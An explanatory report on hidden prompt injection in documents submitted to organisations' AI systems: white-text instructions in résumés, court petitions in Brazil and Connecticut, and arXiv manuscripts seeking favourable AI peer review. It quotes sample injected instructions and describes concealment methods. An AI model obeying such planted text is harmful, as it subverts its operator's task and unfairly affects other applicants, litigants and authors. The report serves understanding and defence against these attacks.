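# Hidden instructions in text that the public submits to organisations' AI systems

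## How text from outsiders reaches an organisation's AI

Employers, courts, academic conferences and help desks receive large amounts of text from outsiders. Many now pass it through a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text and follows instructions given in ordinary language. Some senders have responded by adding passages meant only for the software. For example, a job applicant may add a line of white text to the white background of a résumé. A recruiter who opens the file won't see the line, but the program that extracts the text will pick it up. The line may be an instruction to recommend the applicant, or just a list of skills.

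Hiring is a convenient example because the companies that sell screening software publish manuals for it. According to *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), 90% of US employers use AI tools to sort and rank job seekers, and most of those employers rely on the same few vendors. Companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to the same article.

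### From upload to decision

Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review* is a guide to one applicant tracking system, the software employers use to collect, search and rank job applications. Before an applicant uploads anything, a recruiter who uses the system writes a prompt for each hiring criterion, phrased as if for a junior colleague. Each prompt covers one skill that a résumé can prove.

Software has to convert a PDF into something a model can process. Most PDF résumés contain a text layer, the machine-readable text stored in the file, which the software copies out. Jobvite's *Talent Fit*, a résumé-matching tool, can match a PDF only if it is a "text PDF", which presumably excludes plain scans. Model providers now use page images as well. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's interface for developers extracts both the text and an image of each page from a PDF and sends both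 to any model that can process images. It extracts only the text from a Word file. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same arrangement for PDFs sent to its Claude models, with each page's extracted text placed beside the page's image.

The software then combines the résumé with the operator's instructions. Talent Fit is also available in a product called Lever, whose *Talent Fit AI Brief* says that the tool anonymises the résumé and prompts an LLM to act as a recruiter and compare it with the job description. The comparison uses nothing else from the application. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a system in which the LLM only identifies skills in the two documents, and ordinary code computes the match score with a fixed formula.

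The output depends on the product. Ashby's model marks each criterion as met, not met or undecided, with its reasoning. The recruiter can sort candidates by the percentage of criteria met, filter them, and act on a whole filtered group at once. Greenhouse, another vendor, sorts applicants into match categories from strong to limited, with a separate label for those a person must review. Greenhouse names OpenAI as the provider for this feature, so a résumé may pass through the systems of an employer, a software vendor and a model company before anyone looks at it.

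In hiring, the AI's output goes to a person, who makes the final decision. Greenhouse stresses that its software neither advances nor rejects anyone. The recruiting platform hireEZ also leaves final screening decisions to people, according to Kingery's (2026) Duke University article *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*. But human review may not give much protection. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had people screen résumés with racially biased AI recommendations, and found that the advice could sway even those who thought it poor or unimportant. According to the trade publication HR Dive, people working alone or with a neutral model chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. Those with a moderately biased model adopted its preference, and those with a severely biased one made decisions only slightly less biased than its recommendations.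 The experiment did not involve hidden text, but a model steered by hidden text also presents its result as a recommendation, and the recruiter has no obvious reason to treat it differently.

### The text layer and the visible page

A PDF stores its characters with directions for drawing them, such as font, size, colour and position. A viewer follows these directions to draw the page. Even when it works correctly, an extraction program usually copies the characters without the directions, so white letters on a white background come out as ordinary text, indistinguishable from the rest of the document.

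Honest documents can also have a text layer that differs from the visible page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched nearly 200,000 résumés from hireEZ for hidden content. Their false alarms included watermark fragments left by conversion tools and decorative lettering in the same colour as the background. Such a difference is therefore a reason to look closer, but it does not prove that anyone meant to cheat.

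The gap between what a document displays and what software reads from it is older than LLMs. *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) showed that a PDF could display one text to readers and give another to services such as search engines, plagiarism detectors and the systems that assign conference papers to reviewers. Those services relied on the stored text because optical character recognition, which recovers words from a picture of the page, took too much processing.

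Today's models receive images of a document's pages in addition to its extracted text. OpenAI's interface lets developers choose how much visual detail the model receives, but it includes the extracted text whichever setting they choose. An operator who wants to keep hidden text out has to strip or flag it before the model receives the file.

### Why a model can take data for an instruction

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and write something else. The model followed that instruction, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain such a trick. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem "prompt injection", which means placing text in material that an LLM will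 read so that the model departs from the task its operator set. Within the week, users got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, built to reply to any mention of remote work, to issue threats.

Willison traced the weakness to the way developers built products on GPT-3, by adding the user's text to the end of their own prompt to make one string. The name "prompt injection" refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed that by sending the command and the data to the database separately, and Willison hoped that LLMs might eventually accept the same separation. In a note added to the post in April 2023, he called this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

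The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later warned against the comparison with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, used the example of a recruiter's tool. The operator instructs the tool to score a CV against the job's requirements, and the CV is the data. A database engine handles commands and stored values separately. An LLM processes the employer's instruction and the candidate's hidden sentence as parts of one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones.

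Developers use tags to mark which parts of the sequence came from the user and which from an outside document. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal states of several models and found that they identify the source of a passage more by how it is written than by its tag. Today's models also convert instructions and data alike into points in one mathematical space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no method can prevent every injection in such models unless the architecture enforces a separation between the two. The proof does not give the success rate of any particular attack, and a well-defended system might resist most attacks. David C concludes that operators can lower the likelihood and impact of an attack, but should not use an LLM where they cannot tolerate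 the remaining risk.

In the first examples of prompt injection, the attacker typed directly into the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by someone who has no direct access to the model and instead plants text in material it will later process. They found that instructions on a web page could affect Microsoft's Bing Chat while remaining invisible to the user who had the page open. Some of the attacks they describe rely on a search to retrieve the text, while in others the attacker sends it, for example by email. A résumé with a hidden instruction is of the second kind, and David C gives such a CV as the standard example of indirect prompt injection.

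Submitted documents are a small part of this area. The submitter is an outsider who uses a channel the organisation provides, such as an application form, a court's filing system or a support address, and the target is the organisation's own AI system. The subject excludes people who try to talk their own chatbot out of its rules, and web pages that contain instructions for any assistant that visits. Submitters also know little about the system they are targeting. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who knows that automated screening is common but cannot see the employer's prompts or parsing software and cannot query the system.

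### Orders and added keywords

Hidden text in a résumé can contain an instruction to the model, such as to rate the candidate highly. Zhang and colleagues call this instruction injection. Other hidden text only adds content, such as skills, past jobs, certificates, or requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement. They call this data injection, and it made up more than nine in ten of the cases they detected.

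Extra keywords can affect any software that matches words, including applicant tracking systems that have no LLM and so can't follow hidden instructions. They could in principle also get through a design like PageUp's, because its fixed formula counts whatever skills the extraction step supplies.

It is debatable whether added keywords count as prompt injection. In David C's account, prompt injection depends on the system treating data as an instruction, which never happens with a concealed list of programming languages. The model still carries out its operator's task, but on false evidence. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless include such cases in their totals, so less than a tenth of their headline figure represents applicants who try to give the system instructions.

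Applicants hid keywords before LLMs were common in hiring. Zhang and colleagues found hidden skills and job-related text among the oldest résumés in the hireEZ collection, which date from 2019. In *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*, Schneier (2023) relayed a Washington Post report about applicants who pasted keywords or a whole job description into their résumés in white to get past programs that relied on simple pattern matching. Schneier, a security specialist, called the idea clever but doubted it would get anyone a job, because people would eventually notice the missing skills. In the Fortune article *Job seekers are using tricks like the ‘white font’ hack*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported that by the end of 2024 the trick had been around for years and was making a comeback as AI screening spread.

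Some people may send such a file without knowing that it contains hidden text. Tianlong Chen, who co-wrote the hireEZ study, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates that already included the text.

### When the AI summarises, ranks or acts

If the model only summarises documents, hidden text can distort a summary, but the reader can still check the original. The University of Michigan's guidance page *Resume Screening* asks hiring staff to verify AI summaries against the original application. This should expose an invented qualification, which would appear in the summary but not on the visible page, though an overly favourable summary would be harder to catch.

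Ranking weakens this protection because it determines which applicants the recruiter reads about first and, when hundreds apply, perhaps which ones the recruiter reads about at all. It also affects other applicants, because everyone who moves up the list without cause pushes someone else down. Chen thinks any system that uses AI to score, filter or decide could face similar attacks, and the examples in Kingery's article range from conference paper review to visa applications.

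The danger is much greater when the model can use tools. A help-desk assistant might be able to open customer records, send email or run code, and a stranger's text could then trigger those actions. David C says the worst case is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the same tools. An agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, may also combine material from many sources in a single prompt. Neil Gong of Duke, another co-author of the hireEZ study, points out that one untrusted source among them is enough to steer the agent. David C mostly recommends defences outside the model, in ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. One simple rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant that handles email from strangers would then have no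 access to privileged tools.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A case report, such as a court ruling or a security disclosure, shows that something happened at least once, but not how often it happens. Cases usually become public because somebody noticed the hidden text, so published cases probably over-represent clumsy attempts.

Measurement studies count how often hidden text appears in a defined collection. The reliability of that frequency depends on the detector and on how the collection was chosen. These studies may not show whether the text had any effect. For example, the résumés that Zhang and colleagues studied had no record of who got an interview, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live hiring systems, to avoid harming applicants.

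An experiment may show that hidden text can change a model's output under the researcher's test conditions. An employer's system may differ from those conditions at every step, from the software that extracts the text to the recruiter who reads the result.

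## Court cases over hidden instructions in filings

Judges who punish someone have to set out the facts and give reasons, so court rulings describe individual cases of hidden text in more detail than most other sources. The best-known rulings come from Brazil, where courts use AI heavily, and from Connecticut in the US.

### The labour court in Parauapebas

A petition that two lawyers wrote for a worker in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, contained a sentence in white letters on a white background. The worker was asking a labour court to recognise an employment relationship and award severance pay, overtime and hazard pay, in a claim worth about R$842,500. According to Lerer, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, the dispute itself was ordinary, and the defendant never filed a response or came to the hearing.

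In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin quotes the sentence from the ruling of 12 May 2026. It is an order, in capitals and with a spelling mistake, for "artificial intelligence" to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command it receives. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the bar association in Mato Grosso, compares this to slipping a court's handwriting expert a note with an order to declare a forged signature genuine.

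Some reports, such as Ward's (2026) *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*, describe the court's own AI as the sentence's intended target. The wording fits the defendant's AI better, because in a Brazilian lawsuit the defendant, not the judge, contests the petition and challenges the documents that come with it. The judge's view of the harm also supports this reading. He found no concrete damage because the defendant had filed no defence that the hidden text could have weakened. Sagin thinks the sentence could have affected either the defendant's software, producing a feeble defence, or the court's, producing a distorted draft of the ruling. In the passages Sagin quotes, the judge refers to an attempt to manipulate the justice system but does not specify whose software the lawyers were targeting.

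The court in Parauapebas had a generative AI tool, Galileu, which helps judges and their staff draft rulings. A regional labour court developed it, and the national council for the labour courts then extended it to the rest of the country. Lerer reports that the Parauapebas court was formally authorised to use it.

Accounts differ on who found the sentence. Marques's *Prompt injection*, Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* and Lerer all credit Galileu. Lerer adds that the discovery came before the judge had read the file. Sagin writes that the court noticed irregularities in the document and changed the colour of the text to reveal the sentence, but confirms that the ruling mentions Galileu. Both accounts could be true if Galileu flagged the document and the judge then checked it.

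Whatever Galileu did in this case, other courts' tools might not do the same. Sagin warns lawyers not to assume that court systems filter out hidden text. Based on the public documentation, Sagin finds that courts rely mostly on human review, activity logs and staff training for protection, not on cleaning PDFs when they arrive.

The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior, fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 or $16,000. They are jointly liable for the fine, which goes to the federal government. The judge also notified the Pará bar association and the office that oversees the region's labour courts. The worker still won part of the claim.

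Brazil's code of civil procedure allows fines of up to 20% of a claim's value for offences against the dignity of justice, but it normally exempts lawyers from these fines and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge made an exception. He reasoned that the exemption exists to keep lawyers independent while they represent clients, and that hiding commands for a machine is not part of representing anyone. A lawyer who does so, he held, acts as an "agent of sabotage" and loses the protection. The judge did not hold the worker responsible, because only a lawyer can draft such a petition and a client has neither the technical knowledge nor direct access to the text. Sagin finds this reasoning sound. An appeal would most obviously challenge the exception, because the judge read it into a rule that protects lawyers in general terms.

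The judge also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the document, whether or not anyone used AI to read it or the AI obeyed. This made the case much easier to decide, but it meant the court did not need to find out whether the hidden instruction would have worked.

### Later cases in Brazil

Lawyers in Brazil can reasonably expect software to process their filings. Sagin cites official 2023 figures showing that a national repository already held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents, all converted to plain text for use by AI models. The Supreme Federal Court (STF), which has the last word on the constitution, has used a system called Victor since 2018 to sort appeals by topic. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which hears appeals on other federal law, has a system for analysing them, and many state courts have built their own.

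More cases soon followed the one in Parauapebas. On 9 June 2026, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) reported recent cases in São Paulo, Pará and Paraíba. Ten days later, PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) reported that a judge in Sousa, a town in Paraíba, had found hidden commands in a petition and imposed fines totalling R$32,800 on the lawyer.

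The STF detected its first case in September. The lawyer in that case represented a Black public servant who had obtained a post with the Minas Gerais prosecution service under a racial quota but lost it when the state's courts found a mistake in the order of appointments. The lawyer hid the same passage twice in one of the documents filed with the STF. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) describes more than 400 words under a heading that presented them as strong arguments for granting the appeal. The passage set out the client's case and suggested how the court should decide.

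Unlike the blunt order in Parauapebas, this passage was mostly legal argument of a kind that the lawyer could have put in the visible text. In the terms used for résumés, it is closer to data injection than to instruction injection. But neither the judge nor the opposing party could see it, so nobody could answer it.

The court's technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin, who was handling the appeal. Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026) attributes the discovery to a tool that the court's technology staff had developed to identify malicious interference. Zanin said he does not use AI to analyse cases, so he had no AI output that the passage could distort. The lawyer admitted responsibility and said the client did not know about the text. When online voting opened on 25 September, Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine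 of two minimum wages, or R$3,242. Zanin also reported the matter to the bar and to federal prosecutors.

A second case at the STF followed within a week, involving a lawyer for a man accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023, when supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed government buildings in Brasília. Ferreira Júnior (2026) reported in *Moraes multa advogado por incluir comando oculto em petição para burlar IA* that the court's system found an instruction to "deny all GPT commands" in small letters at the top of the petition. Unlike the passage in Zanin's case, it contained no request for a particular decision. If a tool had followed the instruction, it would most likely have failed to produce a summary, which might have led someone to look at the file.

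According to Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026), Moraes fined the lawyer R$5,000, and the case again went to the bar and to federal prosecutors. The lawyer denies knowing about the text and has appealed, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026).

RedeTV! also describes a petition in a murder case at the STJ that contained a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to interpret it in favour of the defence. That case went to federal prosecutors and the bar in Paraíba. The stakes were higher than in the labour dispute, and this time the instruction plainly suits a reader who weighs the defence's arguments, such as the court.

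By 11 November, the STJ had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. Luis Felipe Salomão, a justice of the court, said that all the systems it uses daily have barriers against this kind of fraud. The count includes only filings that the court caught, so it does not show how well the barriers work, which depends on how many filings get past them.

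The Brazilian television programme *Fantástico* gave a broader count on 1 November, reporting that the courts had identified 83 cases. According to RedeTV!, this figure covers state courts as well as the STJ and the STF. The STJ's 40 filings should not be added to it, because some of them may already be among the 83 cases and one case can involve several filings. Neither figure can be converted into a rate, because the number of filings that the courts searched is not given. The figures do show that the practice in Brazil extends well beyond a few lawyers.

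The punishments do not closely match the length or ambition of the hidden text. The two justices proposed a penalty of R$3,242 for more than 400 words that the lawyer had hidden twice, while the single sentence in Parauapebas cost two lawyers about R$84,250, partly because the labour judge set the fine as a share of a large claim. Brazilian judicial bodies have begun to issue guidance, such as CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note for judges in Minas Gerais.

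### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In October 2025 Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut's Superior Court, alleging privacy violations, discrimination and other wrongs. Elliott later asked for a default, which a court can enter against a party that has failed to respond as the rules require, but the chief clerk refused. On 24 July 2026 Elliott asked again in a document titled "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default".

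Elliott's motion contained instructions in white, 3-point type, under the heading and again at the end. They told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the motion and work towards reversing the clerk's refusal. Elliott's next filing included part of the same text. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes the judge's decision at length, including his finding that Elliott repeated the instructions so that a model would process them several times.

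*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader was reading the case on paper when he noticed some odd white space. In the order that followed, quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the court explained that the two filings seemed to have more white space than Elliott's others. The hidden text was in tiny white letters but still took up several lines. The judge ordered Elliott to appear and explain why the court should not impose a sanction, and warned against concealing text.

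Elliott's next filing contained more hidden text, this time in white, which the judge described as "general nonsense". On the morning of the hearing, Elliott filed two further documents, one with a hidden greeting hoping that nobody could see it and the other with a hidden link to a video. These messages contained no instructions to an AI, but they mattered because Elliott could no longer claim to be unaware that the court objected to hidden text.

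At the hearing, Elliott called the original instructions an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages a joke. Spader did not find this credible. In a 14-page decision dated 6 August, he found that Elliott had placed the first instruction intentionally and kept concealing content after the court had identified the practice.

Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the instruction "had no impact on a ruling". Like the judge in Parauapebas, he considered the attempt itself wrong. He compared it to a concealed falsehood, which is improper even if the person it was meant to deceive never reads it. He also defined the possible targets broadly, as any tool that a judge, a clerk or an opposing party might use. This matters because a defendant's lawyers may well put a long motion through an AI tool even if the court does not.

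Connecticut had amended its court rules in June 2026 to make everyone who signs a filing responsible for verifying any citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI produced. These rules were of limited help in this case. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) recounts that Spader recognised they dealt with unreliable AI output, such as invented cases, whereas Elliott had tampered with the input. Spader therefore relied on older principles: the good-faith certification that every filer makes, the duty of candour, and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

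Spader mainly argued that hidden text is the same kind of communication as speaking privately to a judge about a case, which a party may not do because the other side has no chance to reply. Elliott had written to the court's tools without the opponent's knowledge. Spader pointed out that Elliott could have raised any concern about AI openly, and took the decision to hide the text as evidence of a malicious purpose. His argument about private communication would apply equally to the hidden legal arguments in the first STF case, even though most of them were not instructions.

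Spader also cited a Brazilian ruling, apparently the one from Parauapebas. The law firm Alston & Bird describes that case as one in which the court's AI tool caught the hidden text. Spader translated the ruling with Google's Gemini and checked his own legal authorities with an AI feature of the research service Westlaw. He presented both tools as aids to his own judgment. Even a court that does not review filings with AI may use it on other documents, some of which will come from outsiders.

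Spader sanctioned Elliott by withdrawing the right to file electronically, and imposed no fine. Elliott must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper, but can continue the case and still use AI to prepare filings. Spader called the sanction the narrowest measure that would reliably address the conduct. Alston & Bird agree that it should prevent further injections, which they regard as an inherently digital tactic. Elliott disputed this, telling 404 Media that faint text could survive on paper and be picked up when the clerk scanned it. That is possible in principle, but a printed page no longer carries the original file's text layer.

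Reporters at 404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When they asked whether the document contained a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed one and ignored it. This result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence. The reporters describe only one attempt, and the motion repeated a request that the clerk had already turned down, so ChatGPT might have rejected it on its merits. ChatGPT also mentioned the injection only after a leading question, and a model's explanation of an earlier answer is not a reliable record of how it reached that answer.

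Brendan Palfreyman, the lawyer who brought the filings to public attention, described the case in Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). The word "documented" matters because earlier attacks may have gone undetected, and this one came to light because a judge paid attention to the spacing of a motion.

### The attempts that nobody caught

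About a year before the Connecticut decision, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel wondered in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether litigants would copy a trick he had read about in academic papers and hide words in filings to influence the tools that judges and clerks were starting to use. He imagined a summary that leans towards one side's argument, an automated check that approves a defective filing, and a sorting program that moves a case to the front of the queue. He presented these as a thought exercise, said he was no security expert, and allowed that court software might already strip out hidden text.

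Schlegel was right that people would try to influence courts with hidden text. The rulings in Parauapebas, Connecticut and the first STF case do not show any of the outcomes he feared. In Parauapebas there was no defence for the text to weaken, and in the other two cases the judges said they did not use AI for the work the text was meant to influence. Hidden text may still have affected a court's work without being noticed. If a hidden sentence biased an AI summary that the judge relied on, the judgment would look like any other, and the losing party would have no particular reason to suspect anything.

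The cases courts find also depend on how they search. The STF announced its first case after its staff had built a tool to detect hidden text, and its second came within days. Lawyers there may have just begun to hide text in filings, or earlier examples may have gone unnoticed. A rise in the number of known cases could have either cause.

Sagin expects that later audits will easily find hidden text in the national repository, because it stores documents as plain text. Audits should catch a sentence that opens by addressing artificial intelligence, since no ordinary petition would contain one. They would be less likely to catch the hidden arguments in Zanin's case, which read like the rest of the petition in plain text. An auditor would need the original file to see that the lawyer had concealed them.

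The headline of Tavares's article includes a remark that the known cases are only the tip of the iceberg. Ramos Neto, in *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual*, is also concerned with undetected cases, and treats a failure to detect hidden text as a breach of the Brazilian judiciary's rules on AI. There may well be many more cases, but their number cannot be worked out from the known ones.

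## Searches of academic manuscripts for hidden prompts

Researchers often post papers online before a journal or conference has reviewed them. Anyone can download these preprints and search them for hidden text. Résumés are not public in this way, so Zhang and colleagues depended on a recruiting company's private collection.

The largest preprint archive, arXiv, is especially easy to search. According to Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), it receives more than 20,000 preprints a month, and for about 93% of its papers it publishes the source files as well as the PDF. Authors write these files in LaTeX, a typesetting language that uses ordinary characters for both text and formatting commands, so a sentence that is invisible in the PDF is readable in the source. Earlier versions stay public even if authors upload a corrected version or withdraw the paper.

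Hidden text in a paper is usually meant for peer review, in which other researchers read the paper and advise on whether to publish it. Some reviewers now upload the paper to a chatbot and ask for an assessment, and an author who hides an instruction is relying on them to do so.

### Nikkei's 17 preprints and Lin's 18

On 1 July 2025 the Japanese news outlet Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints on arXiv. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* summarises the findings. Most of the papers were in computer science. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University, the National University of Singapore, and the University of Washington and Columbia University in the US. The instructions were in white or tiny type and contained phrases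 such as "give a positive review only".

Ten days later the journal Nature reported its own count of 18 preprints, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries. The two counts of papers are nearly the same, but Nature's count of institutions is much higher, probably because it included every author's affiliation, not just the lead authors'.

The most detailed analysis is Lin's (2026) *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, ran web searches restricted to arXiv on 7 July 2025, using phrases like those Nikkei had reported. Lin found 18 manuscripts, one more than Nikkei had, and sorted them by the type of instruction they hid.

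| Type | What the hidden text asks for | Manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | Praise only, in some cases with an explicit ban on negative points | 10 |
| Acceptance | A recommendation to accept the paper, with reasons supplied | 3 |
| Combined | A positive review and a recommendation to accept | 2 |
| Detailed outline | A review built on a fixed list of strengths, with only minor and easily fixed weaknesses | 3 |

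All 18 cases Lin found are instruction injection, whereas more than nine in ten of the hidden passages that Zhang and colleagues detected in résumés only added content. Part of this difference comes from the search method, because Lin looked for phrases that give a reviewer orders and so would have missed papers that hid only keywords or praise.

The same method would miss instructions with unfamiliar wording or in a language other than English. Lin describes the 18 papers as a lower bound and warns against treating them as an estimate of how common the practice is. They are a tiny share of the papers arXiv receives in a single month, but nobody knows how many the searches missed.

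### Signs of copying

The 18 manuscripts contain only six different texts. Seven papers have the same two-sentence instruction, and an eighth has that instruction with a few added words addressing LLM reviewers. The combined type joins two texts that also appear separately in other papers. Lin thinks the repetition suggests that authors shared the wording instead of writing their own. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, also reports that many researchers appear to have copied one another.

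Copying explains the repeated wording better than the search method or a research group's reuse of its own text. A search for a stock phrase returns papers that share it, which may account for some of the similarity, but not for the detailed outline of more than a hundred words that appears in three papers. A single group might have reused its own text in several papers, but this is unlikely to account for most of the repetition, because Nikkei's 17 papers had lead authors at 14 institutions.

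Smithsonian magazine relays Nature's suggestion that the trend began after a social media post in November 2024. In the post, Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, proposed hiding guidance for LLMs in papers as a response to harsh AI-written reviews.

The dates of the papers fit this account. An arXiv identifier begins with the year and month of the paper's first appearance, and Lin also gives the version that contains the hidden text. Six of the 18 papers first appeared before November 2024, and Lin lists all six in a second or third version. The 11 papers that Lin lists in a first version all appeared in January 2025 or later. One of the older papers went online in June 2024, but Smithsonian magazine dates the copy with the hidden text to December, a month after Lorraine's post. Authors seem to have added instructions to existing papers when they revised them. The dates suggest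 that the practice was new in the winter of 2024–25, but they do not prove that authors got the idea from Lorraine.

### How authors and institutions responded

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, reproduces part of Nikkei's article. An associate professor at KAIST who co-wrote one of the papers called the hidden prompt inappropriate because it encouraged positive reviews even though the rules prohibited using AI to review papers. The professor said the authors would withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where they were due to present it. KAIST said it had not known about the prompts, did not tolerate them, and would use the incident to set guidelines on AI. A professor at Waseda defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI.

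On 10 July, NUS said that the paper was no longer under peer review and that the version on arXiv had been corrected, according to CNA's *NUS researchers tried to influence AI-generated peer reviews*. The paper was about how language models reason, and five of its six authors worked at NUS and the other at Yale. The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025) confirms that it was one of the 17 papers in which Nikkei found hidden prompts.

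Smithsonian magazine reports that other authors also withdrew their papers from conferences or asked arXiv to remove them. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, looked for the 18 papers Lin had identified that August and found 17 still online. Some of those 17 may nevertheless have been withdrawn or corrected, because arXiv keeps the earlier versions of a paper when its authors post a correction, and only adds a notice when they withdraw it.

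### Larger searches in 2025 and 2026

Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, wanted real examples to test a detector on. Starting with the surviving papers from Lin's list, Murray searched the web for known phrases, then opened each document to check whether a reader could see the instruction. The resulting collection contained 22 PDF preprints and 20 web-page preprints with hidden prompts. Because arXiv offers many papers in both formats, some may be counted twice. The number of distinct papers could therefore be anywhere from 22 to 42, which is more than Lin's total even at the low end.

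Murray excluded any document containing the word "prompt". This removed research on prompt injection, which quotes hidden instructions openly, but it must also have removed many papers about language models, where the word is common. Researchers in that field are among those most likely to know about hidden prompts, so the collection may under-represent them.

One of the preprints appeared to be under review at the time for a computational linguistics conference, and Murray notified the editors. Another contained an instruction for any AI reviewer to include a particular phrase in the review and change nothing else, so that the authors could detect AI use. Murray also found hidden prompts in two theses and a book chapter. One of the thesis prompts seemed designed to wreck any AI summary of the document. The hidden text in all 18 manuscripts on Lin's list was meant to win a good review, but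 Murray's findings show that hidden text in academic documents can have other purposes.

Murray then ran the detector on the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025 that were still available on OpenReview, a site where conferences manage and publish submissions. It flagged three papers, all of them false alarms. Three other papers had dropped out after acceptance, perhaps including the one from KAIST.

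The absence of hidden prompts in the published papers does not show that the submitted versions had none. ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in papers they had originally accepted, and the authors had probably removed them before the final versions went online. The detector could also have missed some, since it looks for passages that resemble ten stock phrases.

Pennekamp and colleagues, most of them at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, conducted the largest search. They examined all 2.7 million arXiv papers from 1991 to the end of 2025 that have source files, or 4.3 million sets of files including older versions. They mainly looked for material that authors had published by accident, such as passwords and private notes, but also searched for instructions to language models.

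Pennekamp and colleagues confirmed earlier finds in PDFs and also checked text that authors had "commented out", or marked in the source so that LaTeX ignores it. They found hidden instructions in the commented-out text of nine submissions and confirmed each by hand. Such text never reaches the PDF, so it cannot affect a reviewer who uploads the PDF to a chatbot. The researchers suggest that the instructions may have been active earlier, for example during peer review, and that the authors commented them out before posting the papers.

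If so, the nine submissions are rare traces of something that searches of finished PDFs cannot detect. More innocently, an author could have drafted an instruction, then decided against it and never submitted it. Authors who deleted the line completely would have left no trace. The number of attacks could therefore be lower or higher than nine. Dividing nine by 2.7 million would also be misleading, because most of those papers predate the use of LLMs in peer review.

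The same search found 537 submissions whose commented-out text contained typical chatbot phrases, such as "As an AI language model". These phrases were probably left over from using AI to write the papers.

None of these searches provides an up-to-date total for arXiv. In September 2026, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* still used the 18 preprints Lin identified in July 2025 as its evidence that authors had tried to manipulate AI reviewers. Lin's count came from searches on a single day, less than a week after Nikkei's report.

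### Hidden prompts in journals and on other servers

In July 2025 Lin also searched four other preprint servers, which cover the social sciences, psychology, biology and medicine, and found no hidden prompts. A search of Google Scholar found none in published, peer-reviewed papers. Lin suggested that the tactic might still be confined to where it began, or might depend on the skills and habits of computer scientists.

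By November 2026 hidden prompts had turned up in both places. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint on SSRN, one of the servers where Lin had found none. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who investigates problems in published research, found the preprint while searching Google Scholar for injection prompts out of curiosity. A tiny text box in one of its figures contained a request for a "balanced but ultimately good review". Brown thought this could only reasonably be read as an instruction to an AI reviewer, and reported it on PubPeer, a site for comments on scientific papers. The journal version does not contain the text box.

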